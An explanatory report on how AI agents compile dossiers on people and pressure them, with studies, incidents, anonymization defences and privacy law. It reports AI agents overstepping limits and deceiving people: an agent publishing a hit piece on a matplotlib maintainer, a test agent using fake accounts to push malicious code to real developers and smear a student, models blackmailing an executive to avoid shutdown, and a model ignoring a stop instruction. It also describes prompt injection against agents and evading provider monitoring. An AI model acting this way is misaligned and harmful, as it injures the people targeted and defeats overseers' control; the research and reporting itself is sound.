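More computation helps an agent find people whom a short search would miss. In Wen and Li's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra's searches turned up the right person for 42% of interviews, and a higher reasoning setting raised this to 53%. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48%. Across all models, agents named the right person 91% of the time when that person appeared in the results, so most failures happened because the search never found the person. The agents could make only ten searches per interview, and would probably find more people if allowed more searches.

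Better models should also make up fewer facts and handle contradictions more carefully. But if two women share a name, age and town, and no available page shows which of them went bankrupt, even a good agent can only report that it can't determine which one it was.

Agents also cannot find a fact that nobody has recorded where they can search. In two of the 17 categories of fact in the IcebergExplorer study, at least half of the models found nothing, which Chen and colleagues explain by saying that people rarely post about those subjects. If Ruth Calder has told only her sister that she plans to leave her job, a model might guess it from her posts but could not confirm it. This protection can disappear without any improvement in AI. If the local paper had published the county fair photographs only in print, online searches could not have found the quilt until someone scanned the archive and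 put it online.

### When a threat rests on a false claim

A threat to reveal an affair that never happened gives the target little reason to obey. Someone who wants to use a threat to make an official resign or keep a witness silent therefore needs a damaging claim that is true, or at least hard to disprove. An attacker who only wants to hurt the person can publish a false claim and let others decide whether to believe it.

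True details make false ones easier to believe. A neighbour who read ChatGPT's answer about Holmen could have confirmed how many children he had and where he came from, and might then have believed the rest. Holmen said his greatest fear was that someone could read the answer and believe it, because some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

Confusing two people can also cause a pressure campaign to target the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, when an agent had the right person in its search results but failed to choose them, it named someone else 82% of the time instead of giving no name. If an attacker used such a result to demand that a critic delete an account, the demand could reach someone who had never heard of the account and could not delete it.

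## Recorded uses, from news reporting to pressure on individuals, 2025–2026

In the best-known criminal cases that AI companies have reported, a person directed the model, and the private information came from stolen data. In one case, the model had helped steal it. The model sorted the data and helped decide how to use it, so these cases provide little evidence of how well it could have found the same facts by searching.

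### Extortion with stolen files

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic's reconstruction of one extortion plan included the option of contacting an organisation's major donors individually and threatening to reveal their donations. Anthropic does not report that the criminal tried this.

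The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Claude to profile people from the logs of data-stealing malware. The logs contain what the malware copied from an infected computer, such as passwords and browsing history. Browsing history can reveal an illness or a debt the person has never mentioned online, so a profile made from it could be more useful for blackmail than a dossier made from public sources. But the attacker must first infect the person's computer or buy the logs from someone who did.

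### Monitoring critics

In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said that accounts probably based in China had used ChatGPT to edit code and sales material for a monitoring tool. The tool's makers said it would read posts on sites such as X and Facebook and send reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. The tool apparently used another company's open model to read the posts. OpenAI could not confirm that any authority had used the tool.

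In October 2025 OpenAI reported that users had asked ChatGPT about particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information. These requests were reconnaissance, but OpenAI did not establish what the users did with the answers.

A third report, from February 2026, describes a sustained pressure campaign against individuals in much more detail. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on an operation against critics abroad. According to the progress reports, the operation employed hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. Its staff posed as American immigration officials to warn one dissident, and used forged court documents to try to get another's account closed. People ran the campaign, and ChatGPT's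 known role was mostly office work. The February report gives little detail on how the staff had researched their targets.

Governments also screen posts openly. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, and would cancel visas based on the results. The reviews were described as "AI-assisted", which doesn't necessarily mean they used a language model, so they are weaker evidence about language models than the Chinese monitoring tool.

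Even rare errors matter when officials screen this many people. If few of those screened meet the officials' criteria, wrong matches can outnumber right ones. A model could easily make such errors when it has to judge irony, quotation and slang in several languages.

### A performer's legal name

A model can expose someone without anyone planning a campaign. Early in 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had published the legal name and date of birth of an adult performer who had worked under a stage name since 2012. A user had asked who the woman in a video was, and Grok gave more details than the user had asked for. Harassers soon opened Facebook accounts under her legal name.

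This was deanonymization, but it produced only two facts about one person, not a dossier. It isn't clear whether Grok found the name by searching or had learned it in training. The difference hardly mattered to the performer, because the reply was public and anyone could copy it. If an agent had reported only to the person who asked, fewer people would have harassed her, though perhaps with more determination.

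### Reporting on Russia

Journalism is a legitimate use of language models' ability to read more posts than people can. BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations unit, has used AI agents to sift Russian social media. Reporters have limited access to Russia, and public posts are one of the remaining ways to learn what is happening there. Journalists direct the agents and can check their findings before deciding whether to publish them. They still have to consider the people who wrote the posts, who may be prosecuted if a foreign broadcaster makes them easier to identify.

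### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In all these cases a person wanted the information, but in February 2026 an AI agent researched and publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, apparently without being instructed to. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the attack followed a routine decision. He had closed a code change from the agent, MJ Rathbun, because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The maintainers had also set the task aside for beginners to practice on.

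MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an agent work on its owner's computer and across the internet with little supervision. The agent responded to the rejection with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and urged readers to oppose "gatekeepers" like him. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable".

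The agent's research was shallow compared with the dossiers in the experiments. It went through Shambaugh's record of code contributions and used his work on making matplotlib faster to call him a hypocrite. It then searched the wider web for personal information and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh doesn't say that the agent published an address, a family matter or a secret. Some details in the post were false.

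The agent also had no need to unmask its target, because Shambaugh uses his real name on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. Most of what it used was on GitHub too, where the argument had begun. But Shambaugh had already removed his personal information from data brokers, which collect and sell such details. The post is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could find about someone who had taken no precautions.

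### Who was behind MJ Rathbun

About a week after the post, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The operator described the agent, MJ Rathbun, as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have given it little guidance beyond replies of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post in advance.

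One sentence of this statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, seems to admit the opposite: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Judging by the rest of the passage, the most likely explanation is a missing "not", but the author is anonymous and can't be asked about it.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private matters. It contained no instruction to attack people and no trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared, so the agent may have written some of the instructions it followed.

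Activity logs provide some independent evidence. With help from a reader, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and had published the attack eight hours in. The logs make it very unlikely that a person was typing everything. They can't rule out a single message from the operator telling the agent to retaliate, because they cover only what it did on GitHub.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The last possibility was worth considering. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents that had opened a few weeks earlier, clearly came from humans. Shambaugh cites an early estimate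 that put the human share at 54%.

Shambaugh didn't accept the code despite the pressure, and the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having. The agent apologised, but the attack stayed online and the operator kept the agent running for six more days. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. That figure is an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that an attack can damage a reputation without uncovering anything secret.

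The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute with made-up quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and later admitted that they came from an AI tool. Shambaugh had the time and knowledge to publish a detailed reply on the day of the attack, but someone less prepared might first have heard about such a post from an employer.

### Fake accounts in a British security test

The second case involved more research on real people and a much longer effort to influence them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

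AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Most of these actions were part of one line of activity by a single agent.

That agent worked for 34.5 hours. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's summary of the institute's technical report, reports that it searched the internet for terms from the exercise. Coincidental matches led it to two developers and a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that the simulated network would download the project's software, and decided to get malicious code into that software.

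To do that, the agent needed a maintainer to approve its code. It looked up the maintainers, collected their email addresses and reviewed their activity on GitHub. Then it created several false identities. It used one to submit the code, hidden behind a useful repair, and another to pose as an independent user who had checked the change and found it safe. It timed the comments so that the two accounts would seem unconnected. It also sent five file transfers under invented names, using two to deliver malicious code and three to urge the maintainer to accept the change.

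A student noticed the danger and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, reports that the agent used one of its false accounts to discredit the student. The agent also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident harmed anyone.

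The agent's research covered contact details and professional activity. None of these accounts mentions a search for the maintainers' homes, families or secrets, and the agent did not threaten to reveal anything. It relied on apparent agreement among strangers, which requires little knowledge of the target. The email addresses and GitHub history were enough for it to reach the maintainer and write something relevant, and a longer file might not have helped.

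The agent had also chosen the wrong people. The real project matched the exercise only by coincidence, and the agent based more than a day of work on that match. An early mistake of this kind puts false facts into a dossier. In this case, people who had no connection to the test were exposed to an attempted attack.

### Did the agent know that the people were real?

Human decisions made the incident more likely, although nobody at AISI told the agent to deceive anyone. In the two most serious runs, an error in the instructions put the intended route into the network off limits. Anthropic said this made the exercise very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The instructions also didn't forbid contact with outsiders. These mistakes only partly explain the incident, because agents in some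 other runs went beyond the task's limits even though they had what they needed to solve it.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the institute's technical report leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, based partly on simulated repeats of the exercise. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

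A simple misunderstanding therefore doesn't fully explain the incident. Constantin reports that the model kept attacking even after being told that the targets were real, though newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often in repeat runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. These findings don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, where providers' safeguards are on and the task is usually possible. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

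### Simulated blackmail

In both incidents the agents looked people up but did not threaten to reveal anything. In Anthropic's best-known blackmail experiments, the models did not need to look anyone up, because the private information was already in the inbox they were given. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) had models manage email at an invented company. Some messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and others showed that the same executive was having an affair. Many models connected the two and threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

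The researchers had put the executive's identity, evidence of the affair and a means of contact in the inbox. They had also set a deadline and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The experiment therefore tested what a model would do with a compromising fact, not whether it could have found one. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%). That is troubling, but a model's statements are uncertain evidence of what it takes to be true.

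Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures in other simulations. In one, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a company. In some runs it found records of a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, and in one of those runs it passed the facts to a lawyer and warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

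The model again acted on a damaging fact already in the files it could access, although warning people about a likely fraud is very different from blackmail, and some readers will think the model was right. An assistant with access to someone's email and documents may have more information about that person than any public dossier contains, without running a search. The researchers looked for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the results don't show how common these failures would be in an office.

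### Dossiers and pressure in the same case

No known case combines an agent that builds a dossier on its own with a sustained campaign to pressure the dossier's subject. The AISI incident comes closest, because one agent chose its targets, researched them and kept trying to influence one of them for many hours. But it collected little information and relied on deception about code. The Chinese operation lasted far longer and tried to intimidate people, but hundreds of staff carried it out.

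Language models have uncovered compromising facts and have used such facts as threats, but only in separate cases. One of the December 2026 dossiers exposed a volunteer's affair from public traces, and a file of that kind cost about $100. In the 2025 simulations, models that were given a similar fact often used it as a threat. To do both, an agent would still have to notice which finding it could use against the person, check that the finding is true, and keep up the pressure when the person refuses. The maintainers in both real incidents refused, and neither agent had anything more persuasive to try.

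The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that none has happened. People who give in to blackmail have good reason to keep quiet about it, and someone who receives a threatening message may be unable to tell whether an agent researched them. AI companies can watch for misuse only on their own systems. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. If someone ran an open model on a private computer, no company would have any record of it.

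## Protections tried so far, from rewriting posts to law

To keep her city out of a dossier, Ruth Calder would have to realise that the lift bridge in her complaint about being late for work reveals it, then leave out the bridge and every other clue in the post. Researchers have built tools that find these clues.

### Rewriting a post before it goes online

Ordinary anonymisation software masks names, addresses and other recognisable items, so it misses clues that depend on background knowledge. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of a comment by someone who walked by to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark appeared in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona.

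Their method uses two models. The first tries to infer the author's attributes and explains its reasoning. The second uses these inferences to rewrite the passages they depend on. The first model then tries again, reading only the new version, and the cycle repeats until it can infer nothing more or a set number of rounds is complete. In Ruth Calder's case, the first round might change the lift bridge to "a delay on the way". If the first model still guessed a port on the Great Lakes because the ships stop in January, the second round might change that remark to "it gets quiet in winter".

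The researchers tested the method on 426 short profiles from the 2023 Reddit study. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them. It inferred 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. The method was best at hiding exact locations. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the correct city in only 1.3% of cases, but the correct country in 46.1%. Some of its remaining successes were guesses about what is typical, such as that a person discussing which lipstick to wear is a woman, and rewriting can't prevent these without changing the topic.

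Fifty people rated how well a sample of the texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewritten comments scored 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for the masked ones. More rounds gave more privacy but lost more of the original meaning.

Using GPT-4 for this means sending the unprotected post to a company. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) avoids this by training a small model, which runs on the user's own computer, to imitate a larger one's rewrites. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh improved on this in *GRASP* (2026) by having the small model write eight versions of each text and rewarding those that hid the most while keeping the meaning. When they rewarded it only for making an attacker guess wrongly, it learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger attacker could still guess correctly.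 They therefore penalised the small model whenever the attacker made a confident guess, whether right or wrong.

The table shows results on comments from SynthPAI, the dataset of invented Reddit users. Another AI model, GLM-5, inferred the attributes and scored the meaning.

| Version of the text | Attributes correctly inferred | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
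| Rewritten by GRASP, balanced setting | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| Rewritten by GRASP, most private setting | 19.5% | 0.42 |

GRASP costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o, so price is no obstacle. But its most private setting removes so much meaning from the text that few people would want to post the result.

### Hiding the person as well as the attributes

A text can conceal its author's age, city and job and still identify them by describing a project that only one person has worked on. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a rewriter called AURA for this problem. It uses a model with web search to find whatever could identify the text's author, then masks those passages and fills the gaps with less revealing text. The researchers tested it on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group.

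Three attacking models with web search still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 interviewees after ordinary software masked the names. They identified 10 to 12 after the 2024 method rewrote the text, and 0 to 7 after rewriting by the versions of AURA that looked for these extra details. AURA kept 72 to 76% of the information a researcher might want from the interviews, compared with 66% for the 2024 method and 96% for masking. Asking a chatbot once to anonymise the text was much less reliable, leaving 11 to 33 people identifiable depending on the instructions and the attacker.

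Wen and Li tested other defences on 143 of their invented interviews, each of which at least one model had already solved. Masking names lowered the attackers' average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered average accuracy to 34%, but would also mislead honest readers. A small model trained on records of earlier attacks found the most revealing passages, which made up less than 3% of the text. Using software to remove them lowered average accuracy to 35%.

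All these methods work only on unpublished text. They can't change Ruth Calder's old posts or anything other people have written about her. The November 2026 authorship study also found that rewriting gives little protection to authors about whom a model has already learned a lot.

### Can people do it themselves?

A rewriting tool also helps only if people think to use it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts from SynthPAI, each chosen to reveal one attribute, and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer. Participants recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% recognised the revealed attribute in all four of their texts.

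The researchers then told the participants what each text revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Even with this help, which people don't get when posting, only 28% of the rewrites prevented the inference. ChatGPT, given the same information, prevented it in 50% of its rewrites. Rescriber, a tool for removing explicit personal details, prevented it in 24% when it replaced those details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer.

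Most people paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. For example, a taxi driver had written that people showed more respect when "driving them around", and a participant changed this to giving people rides, which still suggests a driver. Making a detail more general or ambiguous, or leaving it out, worked better. When ChatGPT rewrote a story about the ghost in Munich's Residenz, a former royal palace, it removed the name but kept the palace, the executed monarch and the ornate halls. But a participant hid the city by writing about "the local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

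The participants worked on invented comments by strangers. They might have taken more care with their own comments, but they might also have found the task harder, since people seldom notice what is unusual about their own surroundings.

### Making public traces harder to collect

Websites can limit how much anyone downloads at once, which makes it harder to assemble a large candidate pool, such as the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in the February 2026 study. But these limits don't affect copies that already exist, and the Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used were in several large public collections. Download limits also do little against an agent researching one person. IcebergExplorer needed only about 13 pages per scholar, no more than a curious visitor might open.

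Publishers can remove the hidden data in files. A photograph can record the camera, time and coordinates, and a PDF often names its author. Chen and colleagues examined 49 images and 49 PDFs that their agent had collected. Seven images still had such data, sometimes including a location, and 15 PDFs exposed their author and the software that produced them. Websites can strip this information automatically on upload. Chen and colleagues also suggest that award announcements could use initials where a full name isn't necessary, which would have helped the students whose university published their class and photograph.

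People can also ask publishers to take pages down. Some of the volunteers in the IcebergExplorer study used the agent's list of sources to file erasure requests, and got the original pages and their copies removed. But the researchers also found that, in some cases, AI search tools still displayed details such as phone numbers after the original posts were gone.

### California's deletion system

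People have a harder time dealing with data brokers one by one, because most have never heard of the companies that sell their details. According to *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, brokers may hold home addresses, precise locations and reproductive health data, and some of this can reach governments and developers of generative AI.

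In January 2026 the agency opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one person's request to every registered broker. It had more than 600 active brokers by July, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). Since August 1, each broker has had to collect the requests at least every 45 days. The broker downloads lists of identifiers, such as email addresses, that have been hashed, or turned into strings of characters that are very hard to reverse. It hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches, so it can recognise people it already has on file without learning the addresses of everyone else who signed up. A record under an old email address may not match.

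In *The Fine Print*, a blog series from a company that makes a privacy app, Tobin (2026) explains the five results a user can see: deleted, exempted, opted-out, record not found and pending. "Deleted" means that the broker has removed the data it had no exemption to keep, so it may still hold other data.

By November 24, 2026, more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP, averaging over 200 deletions each, according to an agency announcement that Tobin quotes. In October the agency had said that at least one broker had deleted data on 99.9% of users. If each deletion represents one broker, about a third of the brokers deleted something for the average user. But the agency doesn't explain in the announcement how it counts deletions, and the figures come from the brokers' own reports.

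The fine for ignoring deletion requests is $200 per person per day, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, so a broker that ignored 1,000 people would owe $200,000 a day. But compulsory audits don't start until 2028, and the agency has already caught brokers giving false information when they registered. In June 2026, The Markup's journalists began recruiting readers to test independently whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026).

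Even full compliance would remove only part of a dossier. California's privacy law exempts information from public records, and DROP doesn't cover newspapers, social media posts or the copies of leaked data that criminals share. The December 2026 agent used all of these kinds of sources, or services that search them. Ruth Calder can't use DROP because she lives in Minnesota.

### Text planted to mislead an agent

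Some people might prefer to leave their pages online and sabotage the agents that read them. A model can mistake text on a web page for an instruction, a weakness called prompt injection. An academic could add a line to a home page instructing any AI that reads it to ignore its task, or plant false facts there for the AI to collect.

Chen and colleagues tested both ideas, separately and together, on IcebergExplorer with four models. They counted a defence as successful if the agent produced unusable output or recorded a planted falsehood. Each defence alone succeeded 0.23% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every other result was zero. The agent probably resists because it limits the model to a narrow task at each step, such as extracting passages about one person, and checks the results before adding them to the file. The researchers used wording from an earlier study, so better-designed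 text might be more effective. Planted falsehoods could also mislead employers and friends who read the page.

### Developers' rules and how they measure refusals

Companies that make language models prohibit some of this in their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid attempts to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their permission. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids collecting private information, such as non-public contact details or health data, without permission. It is less clear how either rule applies to a dossier made entirely from public pages.

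OpenAI addressed that problem more directly in its February 2025 system card for the deep research tool. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI acknowledged that facts which reveal little separately could together give a comprehensive view of someone's life. It said it trained its models to refuse requests for details such as a private person's home address, even when the address is online.

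Developers usually measure refusals by sending a model a set of forbidden requests and counting the acceptable answers. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes a category of such requests for personal data. This kind of test can show whether a model rejects an open request for a stranger's address, but it is of little use for judging an agent that never makes an open request. The IcebergExplorer study also found that one model could refuse every request in one setting and almost none in another.

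Wen and Li show that such a count can also miss people whom a model has identified but doesn't name. They instructed 12 model configurations not to identify the people in the 143 interviews. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, a larger drop than any rewriting achieved, though it rose from 43% to 48% for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. In 58% of those cases, the model still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to find the name with one search. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under these instructions, but its searches found the right person for 62% of the interviews. Anyone who can read an agent's search results, as its operator usually can, could get the name from them.

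### When every step looks harmless

A more basic problem with refusals is that someone can compile a dossier without making any request that a model should obviously refuse. Li's attack on the interviews and IcebergExplorer both worked in such small steps.

Chen and colleagues gave four models a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, then sent them the individual steps of IcebergExplorer's work: scoring search results, extracting passages, updating the file and reasoning about the combined facts. The models completed all of these tasks, except for about 7% of the reasoning tasks, which GPT-4o failed or refused. Stricter training might produce more refusals, but a model that refused to merge two records about a person would be useless for maintaining a customer database.

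Ko and colleagues found that agents linked anonymous records to real people even during harmless tasks, though they did so more often when asked to. A filter that checks requests for bad intentions would miss the cases where nobody meant to identify anyone.

A provider can detect patterns that single requests don't reveal by examining all the activity on an account. One request to check whether a paragraph concerns Ruth Calder isn't suspicious by itself, but 500 requests in an hour for her relatives, address and habits look like an attempt to compile a dossier. An account that compares thousands of pseudonymous profiles with a list of names would also look suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic found the misuse described in their threat reports by investigating accounts in this way. A provider can suspend an account even if the model complied with every request.

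A provider that monitors accounts has to inspect private conversations to judge the purpose of requests, because a reporter investigating a minister and a stalker investigating a former partner may send similar ones. Attackers can also evade monitoring by dividing the work among several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, or by using an open model that no company monitors. The lack of monitoring for open models is a serious gap, because two of the five most accurate configurations in Wen and Li's tests were open models. Account-level monitoring is still the better of the two protections against customers of the large providers, since it can detect a pattern that no single request reveals.

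### Delisting, practical obscurity and mosaics

European law addressed the compiling of personal facts well before language models could do it. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard. A Google search for his name led to 1998 newspaper notices about a property auction to recover his social security debts. The court held that people can require a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, even if the newspaper may lawfully keep the page online. The right does not apply if the public has a stronger interest in finding the page, for instance because the person is a politician. The court reasoned partly that a search for a name lets anyone build a detailed profile from facts that would otherwise be very difficult to connect.

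That reasoning applies well to agents, but delisting works poorly against them because it removes a page only from searches for the person's name. An agent that knows Ruth Calder's hobby and town could still find the page by searching for quilts at the county fair. The court also decided in 2019 that EU law does not require Google to delist pages worldwide.

The two related American doctrines mainly restrain the government, and the court decisions behind them don't prevent a neighbour or a company from buying a dossier. The Supreme Court's 1989 decision on practical obscurity let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record, but it doesn't stop a private person from visiting the courthouses and compiling one. Mosaic theory holds that police surveillance can invade privacy as a whole even if no single observation does. A federal appeals court applied it in 2010 to police who had used GPS to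 track a man's car for four weeks. The court reasoned that nobody on the street would have seen all of his journeys, even though anyone could have seen each one. In 2012 the Supreme Court decided the case on the narrower ground that police had physically attached a tracker to the car. In 2018 it held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records.

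### Does data protection law cover guesses?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This definition is broad enough to include an inferred income or illness, even if the guess is wrong, because it relates to a person just as a recorded one does. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' published declarations of interests, the EU's highest court ruled that naming someone's partner can count as data about sexual orientation, because a reader can deduce the orientation from the name. The GDPR gives such data extra protection.

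California's privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences, even when the business based them on public records. The records themselves remain exempt, so a Californian might have a right to see a company's guess about their income but not the property records used to make it.

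These rights work best against an established company that people can find and write to. Smaller businesses often fall outside California's law, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. A former partner who compiles a file and keeps it private could try to claim that exemption, but it would not cover publishing the file. People also can't send an access request to an anonymous attacker they don't know about.

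### Is joining public facts a violation in itself?

People who think compiling public information can violate privacy often rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. On this view, people share information with expectations that depend on the setting, and moving it elsewhere can break those expectations even if the information was never secret. Ruth Calder's running club lists its Saturday group so that runners can find each other, and her husband's obituary lists his survivors for mourners. Neither publisher meant to tell a burglar when a widow's house is empty. The finished file includes that conclusion, which no source stated and she never had a chance to object to.

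The opposing view is that people are free to read what is public, remember it and think about it. Biographers, reporters and tenants checking a landlord combine facts that their subjects would rather keep apart. In the United States this argument has constitutional weight, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that creating and sharing information is generally protected speech. The legal scholar Orin Kerr's practical objection to mosaic theory also applies here. If no single fact is a violation, a court has no obvious way to decide which additional fact turns the collection into one.

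The disagreement is over whether people have a legitimate interest in facts staying hard to combine. The experiments support the first side's claim about harm. The volunteer whose restaurant posts revealed a family home and a weekly routine faced a risk that no single post had created. But the experiments don't refute Kerr's objection, and a general ban on joining public facts would apply to reporters as well as stalkers.

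Rules about how someone uses a file avoid much of this difficulty. Many countries already make it a crime to demand something from a person by threatening to reveal a fact about them, even if publishing the fact would be legal. A court can judge the threat without deciding whether the research behind it was a violation. But these laws can be enforced only after the threat arrives, and only if the target reports it and the police can identify the sender.
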